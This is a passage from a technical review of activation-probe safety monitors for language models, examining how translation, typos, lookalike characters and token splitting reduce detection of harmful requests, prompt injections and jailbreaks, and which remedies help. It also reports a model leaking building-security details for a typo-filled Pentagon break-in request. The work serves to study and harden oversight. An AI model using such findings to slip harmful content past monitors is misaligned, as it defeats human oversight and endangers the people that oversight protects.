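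The English scores come from cross-validation, so the hard probe on Qwen reached 0.997 on prompts it had not been trained on. But random splits of XSTest put closely related prompts in both training and test data. When Tsatsos kept related prompts on the same side of the split, probes on other models reached only 0.88 to 0.93 in English. The setups differ, but 0.997 is probably too optimistic for new kinds of prompts.

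This leak cannot explain the collapse in Amharic, where the probe failed even though it was trained on the English version of every prompt. But it makes the contrast between languages less certain. Training on the English version helps most when the model represents the translation similarly, which is more likely in French than in Amharic. On new prompts, accuracy in high-resource languages might therefore drop more than the table shows. Balani and Panda could test this by training the probe on four fifths of the English prompts and testing it on translations of the rest, keeping related prompts in the same part.

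Aziz and colleagues appear to have avoided the leak. They learned the direction from a training set and evaluated it on a separate test set of 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language. This prevents the leak only if the prompts are divided the same way in every language, so that no French test prompt is a translation of an English training prompt. They do not state this outright, but each set is the same size in all 23 languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) extended the same dataset, PolyRefuse, by translating its existing training, validation and test sets, which suggests that the prompts were divided before translation. The training and test prompts still come from the same collections, so a probe could succeed partly by recognising which collection a prompt came from.

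### One refusal direction for many languages

Several studies have asked whether a single direction controls refusal in every language. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (a different team from the one behind *False Sense of Security*), created PolyRefuse to find out. From English prompts they computed a refusal direction r, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages scaled to length 1. They then removed it from the model's activations at every layer and token position:

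h′ = h − (h·r)r

Removing the English direction made models answer many more harmful requests in all 13 other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had a similar effect. In Gemma-2-9B, adding the English direction reduced harmful compliance to zero in most languages. In Yoruba, the dataset's one clearly low-resource language, it reduced compliance only from 58% to 28%.

Ivanova repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. Without intervention, the model answered 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English direction lowered these rates to 1%, 41% and 43%. Ivanova concludes that directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusal in any language. This conclusion is too strong for Tajik, since removing its direction raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 25% to 72% in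 Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English. Removing the Bashkir direction barely affected English and made the model answer fewer harmful requests in Bashkir.

None of this shows how well a monitor would work, because steering only shows that a direction influences the model's behaviour, and detection requires harmful and harmless requests to have different scores. If every request, harmful or harmless, had the same component along r and the model refused them all, removing r could stop every refusal, yet a monitor that scored requests along r would have an AUROC of 0.5.

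How well activations cluster can also be a poor guide to whether a model will refuse or a probe will work. Wang and colleagues computed silhouette scores, which are high when activations from harmful and harmless requests form two compact, well-separated clusters. On Llama-3.1-8B the score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet the model answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. A probe can still work well when the score is low, because widely scattered activations can lie on opposite sides of a boundary.

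Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared directions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and also wrote versions adapted to the local culture. For each language, the researchers calculated how much of the English difference between unsafe and safe prompts remained:

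retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

Here each r is the average unsafe activation minus the average safe one, without rescaling. The share was below 10% in every case except Swahili on Llama, where it was 27%. Cultural adaptation made little difference.

A probe can rank prompts well even when the share is small. If the average gap between unsafe and safe prompts shrinks from 10 to 0.6 but scores within each class vary by only 0.1, the probe can still separate them perfectly. A negative share is more worrying because unsafe prompts then score lower than safe ones on average. Llama's share in Amharic was −7.4%, which seems to contradict the results of Aziz and colleagues. But the datasets used for safe prompts differed between languages, and included a general instruction collection for Amharic and a translation corpus for Twi. The comparison therefore mixes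 differences in harm with differences between datasets.

In practice, detection can also succeed where steering fails, and the reverse. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier from directions in the high-resource languages, adjusted it with 32 Amharic examples of each class, and added the harmfulness direction whenever the classifier flagged a request. On Qwen, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful Amharic requests, but the model still did not refuse most of the requests it flagged. Rahbar found the reverse for verb agreement. The direction learned from Hindi did not separate correct from incorrect Hindi sentences, but on average, adding it strengthened the model's preference for correct sentences in other languages more than adding a random direction did.

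## Typos, punctuation and spacing

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found that about three ordinary typing errors per message raised the share of malicious messages a probe missed from 2.6% to 14.6%. A typo usually changes only one or two tokens, far fewer than translation, which changes almost every token in a request. All three researchers work at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

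*False Sense of Security* cites a figure that over 40% of real user inputs contain typos or grammatical errors. The figure comes from another team's paper, *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024). Wang's team had GPT-4 examine 500 messages and also counted those with unrelated content, so the share with typos alone could be much lower.

### Rotation at the typo

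David and colleagues took 100 everyday prompts of 100 to 300 words, replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, and compared the activation at the affected token before and after. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the activation rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average but hardly changed in length. The rotation showed no clear trend from early to late layers.

Some rotation is unavoidable because the typo puts a different token, with a different embedding, at that position. The researchers used only typos that left the number of tokens in the word unchanged, so these angles measure the effect of swapping one token for another.

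The effect fades quickly. About ten tokens after the typo, it was below 15% of its original size at all four layers tested in Llama and at the deepest layer tested in the other two models. A second typo adds to the effect. When two typos were 15 or 25 tokens apart, the combined effect after the second was 1.8 to 2 times that of the first alone.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, offer a possible explanation. They ran models on damaged prompts, replaced the activations at some positions with those from the intact prompt, and measured how much this changed the model's support for the correct answer. The positions of the damaged words mattered most in early layers, but in later layers the positions of intact words mattered more, especially the last one. The activation at a typo can stay far from its clean value with little effect on the answer, because the information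 used to produce the answer has already moved to other positions. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) places part of this repair 20 to 40% of the way through the layers, where more of the neurons that respond to typos were active when the model handled the error correctly than when it did not.

### From an angle to a score

When an activation moves from h to h′, a linear probe's score changes by w·(h′ − h). The change can be no larger than the length of w times the distance between h and h′. If both activations have length R and the angle between them is θ, that distance is the chord of a circle, 2R sin(θ/2), so

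|change in score| ≤ ‖w‖ · 2R sin(θ/2)

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The last column of the table assumes that ‖w‖R = 10.

| Rotation | Cosine similarity | Distance moved | Largest possible change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.985 | 0.17R | 1.7 |
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.52R | 5.2 |
| 50° | 0.643 | 0.85R | 8.5 |

Cosine similarity makes the first two rotations look alike, but the second moves the activation three times as far.

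A probe's score changes by the maximum amount only if the activation moves exactly along w. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B contain 4,096 numbers, so a move in a random direction would typically change the score by about 1/64 (1/√4096) of the maximum. For a 50-degree rotation, the typical change would be 0.13, compared with a maximum of 8.5. Typos may not move activations in random directions, so the real change could be anywhere between these values. The angle gives only an upper limit, and measuring the actual change requires testing the probe on text with typos.

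### Rotation where the probe reads

The probe in this study reads the end-of-turn token, which the chat software inserts after the user's message. A typo therefore affects the probe through the rotation at that token, which can be much smaller than the rotation at the typo itself. The table gives the figures for Llama's last layer.

| Change to the prompt | Distance to the read position | Rotation at the read position |
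|---|---|---|
| Wrong neighbouring key | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
| Final question mark becomes a period | 1 token | 7.9° |
| Final question mark becomes a slash | 1 token | 26.4° |
| An unrelated prompt | | 34.6° |

A rotation of 4.7 degrees moves the activation by 0.08R, about a tenth of the distance for 50 degrees. The discussion in *Latent Undertow* obscures this difference by giving 43 to 56 degrees as the rotation at the read position. Zenity Labs' blog post about the paper, *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, states that a typo moves a prompt's representation further than the gap between two unrelated prompts, but this compares angles from two different positions. The 34.6 degrees between unrelated prompts applies at the read position, where every prompt has the same token, while the larger rotation from a typo applies where the typo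 has changed the token. Ten tokens after a typo, the rotation is only about a seventh of the gap between unrelated prompts.

But in short messages, the rotation at the read position can be large. It was 44 degrees for "What is the capital of Crance?", where the typo comes just before the end and little intact text surrounds it. Three other examples, each one to three sentences long, had rotations of 31 to 46 degrees.

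### Three edits and a strict threshold

To test how this affects detection, David and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama's last layer to separate malicious messages from harmless ones. The 168,440 messages came from 29 datasets, and about a third were malicious, including prompt injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and scams. They trained the probe on clean text and tested it on held-out messages with and without typing errors. They did not repeat the probe tests on the other two models.

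The researchers made up to five edits to each message, as many as it had room for: a typo in the last word, another in an earlier word, a letter capitalised too early, a question mark turned into a period, and a final period added or removed. On average, the edits changed 3.3 characters per message. Several of them fall at the end of the message, just before the read position, so the test is hard on this probe. The test includes no spacing errors; for those, the researchers studied only the rotation they cause.

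The table shows the results next to those of a simple model explained below.

| Measure | Clean | With typos | Simple model, clean | Simple model, with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.9980 | 0.9925 | 0.9980 | 0.9925 |
| Caught at 1% FPR | 97.4% | 85.4% | 95.9% | 86.7% |
| Caught at 5% FPR | 99.5% | 96.7% | 99.2% | 96.4% |

Typos lowered AUROC by only 0.55 points but lowered the share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) by 12 points. AUROC averages this share over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, and most of the loss came at FPRs below 5%, which make up a twentieth of that average. If the loss shrinks steadily from 12 points at 1% FPR to 2.8 points at 5%, the loss across this range lowers AUROC by 0.04 × 7.4, or about 0.3 points, which is more than half of the total drop.

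An AUROC this close to 1 also hides how much the two classes have moved together. Suppose that the scores of malicious and harmless messages follow two bell curves of equal width, whose averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and TPR at 1% FPR = Φ(d − 2.33)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.9980 means that d is 4.07, and an AUROC of 0.9925 means that d is 3.44. The simple model therefore predicts a loss of about 9 points at 1% FPR from the change in AUROC alone, not far from the real 12.

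Other monitors catch even less than one would expect from their AUROC. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that, at a strict threshold, jailbreak detectors caught far fewer attacks of some kinds than they would have if their scores followed bell curves with the same AUROC. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught only 64% of positives at a threshold meant to keep false alarms within 5%.

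The 12-point loss occurred because typos made the probe worse at ranking malicious messages above harmless ones. David and colleagues had already reset the threshold so that 1% of the harmless messages with typos raised an alarm, and the probe still caught only 85.4% of the malicious ones. Most messages' scores barely changed. But on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1, the worst-affected 5% of malicious messages lost at least 0.49, and the worst-affected 5% of harmless ones gained at least 0.185. Because only 1% of harmless messages may raise an alarm, a few with raised scores are enough to push the threshold up. A deployed monitor would need one threshold for both clean and mistyped messages, and its detection rate might differ from both figures in the table.

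It is less clear why the scores changed, because some typos make the tokenizer split a word into more pieces, as lookalike characters do. The rotation measurements avoided this extra splitting, but the probe test did not, and David and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate its effect from the others. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) changed only the token boundaries in one set of prompts and added typos to another, then compared how far each change moved the last token's activation in OLMo-2-7B. Applying a probe to both sets could show how much each change contributes to missed detections.

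The probe might also have used punctuation as a shortcut. If questions were more common in one class of the training data, replacing a question mark with a period would remove a cue the probe had learned. The original probe's results for each edit would help test this, but the paper reports per-edit results only for a probe retrained on typos.

### Whether the model still understands

David and colleagues had three models answer 100 prompts, half of them everyday instructions and half from HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt in its clean form, with the clustered edits described above, and with a typo in every second word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared each reply to an edited prompt with the reply to the clean one. It judged that the model had understood the same intent in 94.6% of 594 pairs, with 99% for the clustered edits and 91% for the scattered typos. It judged the replies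 to be substantively the same in 88% of pairs for the clustered edits and 66% for the scattered typos.

With clustered edits, the models almost always understood the request, so a harmful request that the probe misses is still usable. However, this inference combines results from two sets of prompts. The judge did not examine the messages that the probe missed, many of which were injections hidden in emails, code or an agent's tool results.

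Scattered typos also affected refusals. Across both kinds of edit, 15 of the 294 pairs with malicious prompts changed from refusal to compliance, mostly with scattered typos, and 12 changed from compliance to refusal. In a separate example, Llama refused a typo-free request for help breaking into the Pentagon. When the request was full of typos, Llama again declined but then described the building's security measures.

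### Clustered and scattered typos

Pooling, the first of the three remedies, lets a probe use tokens that the typos did not change. The table shows each probe's drop in TPR at 1% FPR, in percentage points. "Clustered" means the 3.3 edits per message, and "scattered" means a typo in every second word.

| Probe | Tokens read | Clustered | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | end-of-turn token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
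| Linear on averaged activations | last 16 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, averaged | whole message | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention pooling | whole message | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax | whole message | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The single-position probe lost more from three clustered edits than from typos in half the words. This supports the idea that distance matters, since the clustered edits always affect the end of the message. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network at the same position did not help; the new probe lost 12.5 points.

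Pooling over the whole message almost eliminated the loss from clustered edits, but the methods differed greatly on scattered edits. The averaging classifier applies a small neural network to each token's activation, then mean-pools the outputs. It weights all tokens equally, so if half of them contain typos, those tokens make up half of the average.

Attention pooling can learn to do so. MultiMax, Kramár and colleagues' variant of max pooling, computes several scores for each token, takes the highest value of each score across all tokens and adds these values up. A typo affects the total only if it changes a token that supplies one of these values or creates a higher one.

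Uniform averaging probably doesn't fully explain the 16.8-point loss that David and colleagues attribute to it. The linear probe on the last 16 tokens also averages uniformly, but it lost only 4.5 points. Only one of the two classifiers uses a neural network, and they also cover different parts of the message and were trained with different settings. Testing a linear probe that averages over the whole message would help show which difference matters.

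### Training on mistyped text

A developer who wants to keep the single-position probe can train it on mistyped messages. David and colleagues applied four kinds of edit to the training data: a typo in the last word, an added or removed final period, an early capital, and a changed final punctuation mark. Each kind had a 50% chance of appearing in a message, and every message received at least one.

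The table compares this remedy with the original probe and the third remedy, described in the next part. All figures are for the clustered edits at 1% FPR.

| Probe | Caught, clean | Caught, with typos | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| Trained on mistyped text | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 |
| Reads after added sentences | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 |

Training on typos recovered about 70% of the loss without hurting performance on clean text. But the training data included four of the test's five edits, and only the typo in an earlier word was new. Even with this training, the probe caught only 93.8% of malicious messages when a slash replaced the final period, which was one of the edits it had trained on. It is unknown how well the probe would handle other kinds of errors, such as missing spaces or typos throughout the message.

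Retraining a probe can recover only information that is still present in the activations it reads. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this for probes that separate true statements from false ones. They made one to five random character changes, or inserted stray punctuation marks, and trained new probes on the altered statements. The new probes' AUROC still fell as the text became less like ordinary writing, which suggests that the typos did more than shift the activations in a consistent way.

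These probes also read only the last token, which may explain some of the decline. It can't explain all of it, because asking the model directly whether a statement was true also became less reliable. The decline varied widely between models. On simple factual statements, it was slight for Gemma 3 4B and steep for Llama 3.1 70B, although these results also cover other alterations, such as unusual word order and translation. Exact spelling may matter more for judging whether a statement is true than for recognising a harmful request, since a single altered name can make a fact unrecognisable.

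### Reading after added sentences

The third remedy moves the read position away from the typos. After the user's message, the monitoring software adds a fixed instruction, about 30 tokens long, to "take a moment to carefully reflect on the message above" and give a complete answer. The probe reads the activation at the end of this instruction.

The added text does not affect the model's reply. While reading a message, the model stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache. The software runs the model on the added text using these stored results, takes the probe's reading, and then discards everything after the user's message, so the model replies from the end of that message. On Llama-3.1-8B, this took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds when the system processed 32 requests at once.

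In an earlier paper, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) also added text before applying a probe, but their text described the monitoring task. David and colleagues added text that did not describe the task, because they wanted to apply the probe further from the typos.

The new probe lost only 0.6 points to clustered typos. The researchers attribute this mainly to a typo's effect fading with distance, but another of their measurements suggests that distance is only part of the explanation. Moving the added text from the end of the user's message to a separate system message roughly halved the rotation that remained at the read position, cutting it by about 9 degrees in the last layer. That leaves about 9 degrees, which is more than the 4.7 degrees they found just ten tokens after a typo with no added text, although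 the typos may have been in different places in the two experiments.

The retrained probe may also have learned a direction that typos affect less. Its detection rate on clean messages also rose, from 97.4% to 99.3%, so the new position is better for reasons beyond typos. Comparing the old and new probes' score changes with the rotation at each position would help separate these explanations. A test with scattered typos would also be useful, since the published comparison covers only clustered edits, many of them right beside the old read position.

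The improved robustness to typos did not carry over to datasets left out of training. On seven such datasets, the added text raised the average share of clean messages caught from 38.9% to 47.2%. Typos lowered the share caught by 4.5 points with the added text and by 3.5 points without it. The probe with added text still caught more mistyped messages, 42.7% against 35.4%. The loss may be smaller without the added text partly because that probe caught fewer messages to begin with.

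Even the gain on clean messages depends on the setup. In later work, David and Fomin tried a similar neutral request to read the message carefully. On datasets left out of training, this request changed TPR at 1% FPR by −9.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B, +4.7 for Qwen3.5-9B and +17.3 for Gemma-4-12B. Their malicious-or-benign instruction raised TPR for all three models, by 19.6, 4.5 and 24.2 points respectively, but they did not test that instruction on messages with typos.

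## Lookalike characters and changed token boundaries

Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different codes, such as the Latin a and the Cyrillic а. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) attribute their presence in text to copying between systems, encoding errors and deliberate disguise. Replacing a letter with a lookalike usually splits the word into several tokens, so the token boundaries change too. Researchers have studied these changes in language models and text classifiers, but hardly at all in activation monitors.

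### One letter in bytes

Unicode, the standard for digital text, gives every character a number called a code point. UTF-8, the usual storage format, turns each code point into one to four bytes. In hexadecimal (base 16), Latin a has code point 61, which UTF-8 stores as the single byte 61. Cyrillic а has code point 430, which is too large for one byte. UTF-8 splits its binary form, 10000110000, across two bytes, with the first five digits after the prefix 110 and the last six after the prefix 10. The result is 11010000 10110000, or D0 B0 in hexadecimal.

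| Word | Bytes | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| cash, all Latin | 63 61 73 68 | "cash" |
| cаsh, with Cyrillic а | 63 D0 B0 73 68 | "c", "а", "sh" |

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges, based on pairs that were frequent in the tokenizer's training text. Suppose the list joins "c" and "a", then "s" and "h", then "ca" and "sh". Replacing the Latin "a" with Cyrillic "а" (bytes D0 B0) prevents the first merge and therefore the last, so the word stays in three pieces, "c", "а" and "sh". These pieces need not be rare, since Cyrillic "а" is one of the most common letters in Russian. But they seldom appear in this order in the model's training data, and Cyrillic "а" has its own embedding, unrelated to that of "cash".

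### The same characters, cut differently

Re-segmentation changes only the token boundaries. The word "cash" split into "c" and "ash" still consists of the bytes 63 61 73 68. This makes re-segmentation a useful control for lookalike characters, because researchers can measure how much changed boundaries alone reduce a monitor's performance. A byte-pair tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way, so researchers have to give the model the unusual token sequence directly.

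The high scores that Zheng and colleagues reported for re-segmented text came from the best of their three models. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average.

| Model | Cut at random | Cut into single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The loss also depends on the task. When the text was split into characters, Llama's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 44.2% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but only from 88.8% to 83.8% on DROP, where the answers are in a supplied passage.

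Zheng and colleagues also asked Llama to repeat single words that they had split into unusual tokens, and it got 92% right. They then gave it pairs of words, one misspelled and the other spelled correctly but split unusually, and asked which was misspelled. It chose correctly only 56% of the time, close to guessing. The model evidently can identify the word but treats the unusual split as a spelling error. A probe might therefore respond to re-segmented text much as it does to typos, and typos caused David and colleagues' probe to miss more malicious messages.

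The layer where a model recovers words from split text matters for choosing which layer a probe reads. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, split questions into single characters. At each layer, they compared every activation with the model's embeddings, kept the five best matches, and counted how many of the original tokens appeared among them. At the best layer, Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of the tokens, Llama-3.2-3B 56 to 71%, and Qwen2.5-7B 51 to 55%. Gemma recovered most words in its early layers. Llama recovered only about a quarter there and most of the rest in the middle and late layers, so a probe on its early layers may read little more than fragments.

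This count is only a rough guide to how well a model understands the text. Qwen recovered about half of the tokens in a set of easy science questions and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, whereas Llama recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points. Qwen must hold many words in a form that the method misses. A model also may not use a word in every layer where the method finds it. When Yang and colleagues removed the recovered words from the activations, accuracy fell sharply if they started in the early layers but barely fell if they started in the late ones. They did not test a monitor, so the best layer for one is still unknown.

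### Fourteen tokenizers compared

Models differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what their tokenizers contribute. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, data sources and starting weights but a different existing tokenizer. They asked easy multiple-choice questions in ordinary and altered form, and calculated

relative drop = (ordinary accuracy − altered accuracy) / ordinary accuracy

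Drops are relative, so a fall from 95% to 76% is a drop of 0.20. The table shows six of the models. "Styled letters" include full-width, circled and script characters.

| Tokenizer | Lookalikes | Styled letters |
|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Phi-3 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| ByT5 (one token per byte) | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Aya | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.11 | 0.59 |

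Lookalikes did far less damage than styled letters. However, the test had only 40 English questions, which were very easy, such as naming the capital of France, and the answer options mostly stayed in normal characters. If each question had one altered version, a drop of 0.03 would be about one extra wrong answer, so small differences between tokenizers mean little. But the gap between Phi-3 and Aya is large enough to suggest that a monitor's result on lookalike text may not carry over to a model with another tokenizer.

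Findings differ on how much a larger model helps. Altıntaş and colleagues trained Llama-style models of three sizes, and the average drop over all their alterations was 0.26 at 300 million and 1 billion parameters and 0.22 at 7 billion. Yang and colleagues found that size mattered much more for re-segmentation alone, where Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.3 points at 7 billion. The disagreement could be due to the models, since Qwen2.5 comes from a commercial developer, or to the different ways the two teams altered the text.

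### Refusing harmful and harmless requests alike

A model can seem very safe on lookalike text because it has stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes from JailbreakBench, a public collection. They sent them to four open models, first in plain text and then with lookalike characters, inside a template announcing that the request was encoded. For each version they calculated the "harm gap":

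harm gap = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 82 percentage points. With lookalike characters, it refused 99% of both, which reduced the gap to zero. A test with only harmful requests would have recorded the rise from 92% to 99% as an improvement. Qwen2.5-7B still distinguished many harmful requests from harmless ones when they contained lookalikes, refusing 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones.

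Llama could read the altered text. All four models succeeded 88 to 98% of the time when the researchers asked them to decode and restate lookalike requests. The language model that judged the replies also counted irrelevant replies and mere repetitions of the request as refusals, so the 99% refusal rate overstates how often Llama deliberately declined. Of Llama's 200 replies to lookalike text, 37 were repetitions, but leaving them out barely changed the gap.

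The collapse is also specific to this kind of character. When the researchers used Unicode's mathematical bold letters, Llama refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones.

### The template without the lookalikes

The altered requests differed from the plain ones in both their characters and their template. To separate the effects of the two, Zhang and colleagues ran a control that kept the template but left the request in ordinary letters. The table comes from a second run, so its figures differ slightly from those above. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests refused, the share of harmless requests refused, and the difference between the two.

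| Model | Plain text | Template only | Template and lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93%, 10%, 0.83 | 99%, 83%, 0.16 | 98%, 99%, −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93%, 11%, 0.82 | 92%, 12%, 0.80 | 88%, 33%, 0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96%, 16%, 0.80 | 98%, 46%, 0.52 | 93%, 50%, 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 37%, 1%, 0.36 | 60%, 12%, 0.48 | 91%, 64%, 0.27 |

The template's sentence about encoding caused most of Llama's collapse. It made Llama refuse 83% of harmless requests written in ordinary English, with no characters changed. On Qwen, the template had almost no effect, and the lookalike characters caused nearly all of the loss. Without the control using the template alone, a researcher would have attributed the loss in both models to the characters.

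The results don't yet cover lookalike characters without the template. A deployed monitor would encounter this case in copied or badly converted text, where nothing announces the lookalikes. The existing figures can't be used to estimate their effect. On Llama, the template had already cut the gap to 0.16, so the characters could reduce it only a little further. Without the template, they might have reduced it much more or much less.

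### Altering the harmless examples too

A fair test of a monitor applies the same alteration to harmless texts and reports how many of those the monitor flags. Without this check, a monitor that flagged every text with Cyrillic letters among Latin ones would seem to work, because it would catch all harmful lookalike requests, even though it was detecting the mixed alphabets rather than the harmful content. Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers that tested models on transformed requests and found only one that reported how often harmless transformed requests were wrongly flagged.

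Testing only harmful requests can hide progress as well as failure. Zhang and colleagues tested Tülu 3 at three stages of post-training. From the first stage to the last, its refusal rate fell from 99% to 94% on harmful lookalike requests, which could be chance, and from 79% to 48% on harmless ones. The harm gap therefore rose from 0.20 to 0.46.

All of these figures measure refusal, and a monitor could do better or worse. The activations may still distinguish harmful from harmless requests when the model refuses both, just as they distinguished many harmful requests in low-resource languages that models failed to refuse. A monitor's performance probably depends on where it reads the activations. Monitors that read just before the reply largely follow the model's own decision about whether to refuse, so one on Llama might flag nearly all lookalike text.

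### A withdrawn probe

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out whether the activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They learned a harm direction from the activations of all 200 plain requests and applied it to the lookalike versions, where it separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly on all four models. They then withdrew the result because they had learned the direction from the plain version of every request in the test. Balani and Panda's test on translated prompts had the same leak.

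When the researchers kept the test requests out of training, the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, below its score on unseen plain requests. With training sets of equal size, AUROC was 0.19 to 0.38 higher when the probe had been trained on the plain versions of the test requests.

Text length was a separate problem because the harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654. Lookalikes don't change the number of characters, so this cue remains. The probe's lowest AUROC was below 0.654, so in at least one case it ranked the requests less well than length alone did.

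As another control, they included encodings that the models could not read at all, which would be useful in any test of a monitor on altered text. A probe's score on these encodings must come from something other than the text's meaning, so it sets a floor. A probe for the content of the text seemed to work on 14 of 15 encodings by an ordinary significance test, but it clearly exceeded the floor on only two.

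This withdrawn analysis appears to be the only published test of an activation monitor on lookalike characters, and there seem to be no published tests on re-segmented text. The closest evidence comes from the work on typos and from Schwarz's experiment with spaced-out letters, which the 64-token limit distorted. Even if repaired, Zhang and colleagues' test would be small, since a 1% false-positive rate would mean just one of its 100 harmless requests was flagged.

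A better experiment would take texts unrelated to the monitor's training examples and give the monitor three versions of each. The first would be the original. The second would keep the Latin letters but split them into tokens where the lookalikes cause splits, as in "c", "a", "sh". The third would contain the lookalikes. Comparing the monitor's outputs on the first two versions would measure the effect of the token boundaries, and comparing its outputs on the last two would measure the effect of the characters.

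### Normalising the text first

A developer can also convert unusual characters back to ordinary ones before the text reaches the model. Unicode defines several standard conversions. The mildest, NFC, merges an e and a separate accent into the single character é. A stronger one, NFKC, also replaces styled variants, such as full-width and circled letters, with plain ones. XGLM's tokenizer is the only one of the 14 in *TokSuite* that applies NFKC, which explains why XGLM dropped only 0.09 on styled letters while every other model dropped at least 0.58.

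NFKC normalization leaves Cyrillic а unchanged because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, not a variant of Latin a. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) measured the effect on a text classifier that detects machine-written English. Lookalikes made the classifier miss 41% of the texts it had caught before, both with and without NFKC. When Creanga and Dinu replaced common lookalikes using their own table, it missed 2%. The 2% figure applies only to characters in the table, and the researchers did not test the table on other languages.

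The Unicode Consortium publishes a far larger table of lookalikes, the confusables table, with Unicode Technical Standard 39. It maps similar-looking characters to a common stand-in, so software can check whether two names would look the same to a reader. The output is meant for comparison and is hard to read. For example, the table turns m into rn, so "modern" becomes "rnodern". A developer who wants to clean text for a monitor would have to select only the entries that link different alphabets.

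Those entries can damage legitimate text. The Russian word "сор" (litter) consists entirely of lookalikes and would become the English word "cop". Only the second letter of "да" (yes) has a Latin lookalike, so the conversion would mix alphabets within the word and cause the fragmentation it is meant to prevent. Converting only words that already mix alphabets would spare most Russian and Greek text, but it would still turn the biochemistry term "α-helix" into "a-helix".

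NFKC can also discard information. It turns 10² into 102, and the original can't be recovered from the result. Some tokenizers also strip zero-width characters. These invisible characters can break up words unnoticed, but Farsi uses them to control how letters join. Altıntaş and colleagues found that misplaced ones caused an average drop of 0.24 in Farsi and none in Chinese. Stripping them all would also remove the correctly placed ones.

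A text classifier can work on a cleaned copy of the text while the language model receives the original. An activation monitor would need a second run of the model on the cleaned copy, which would use up most of the compute it saves. Cleaning the model's input as well would avoid the second run, but a user who asks about a Russian word or an exponent may then get an answer about something else. Another option that takes less compute is to leave the text as it is, have ordinary software flag mixed alphabets, and run the model again on a cleaned copy only for flagged messages.

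## Sparse features and concepts that span several tokens

Sparse autoencoders break an activation down into thousands of learned features, and people can label many of these with a concept, such as "bribery". A developer could try to make a monitor less dependent on particular words by building it from these features. But many features with such labels respond mainly to particular words, and some don't activate on words they ought to cover.

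### From an activation to features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that works in two steps. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of features z, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_enc, b_enc, W_dec and b_dec are learned. In the standard design, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

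The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises active features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. An SAE may have 16,000 features or more than 100,000, but typically only a few dozen are active on any one token.

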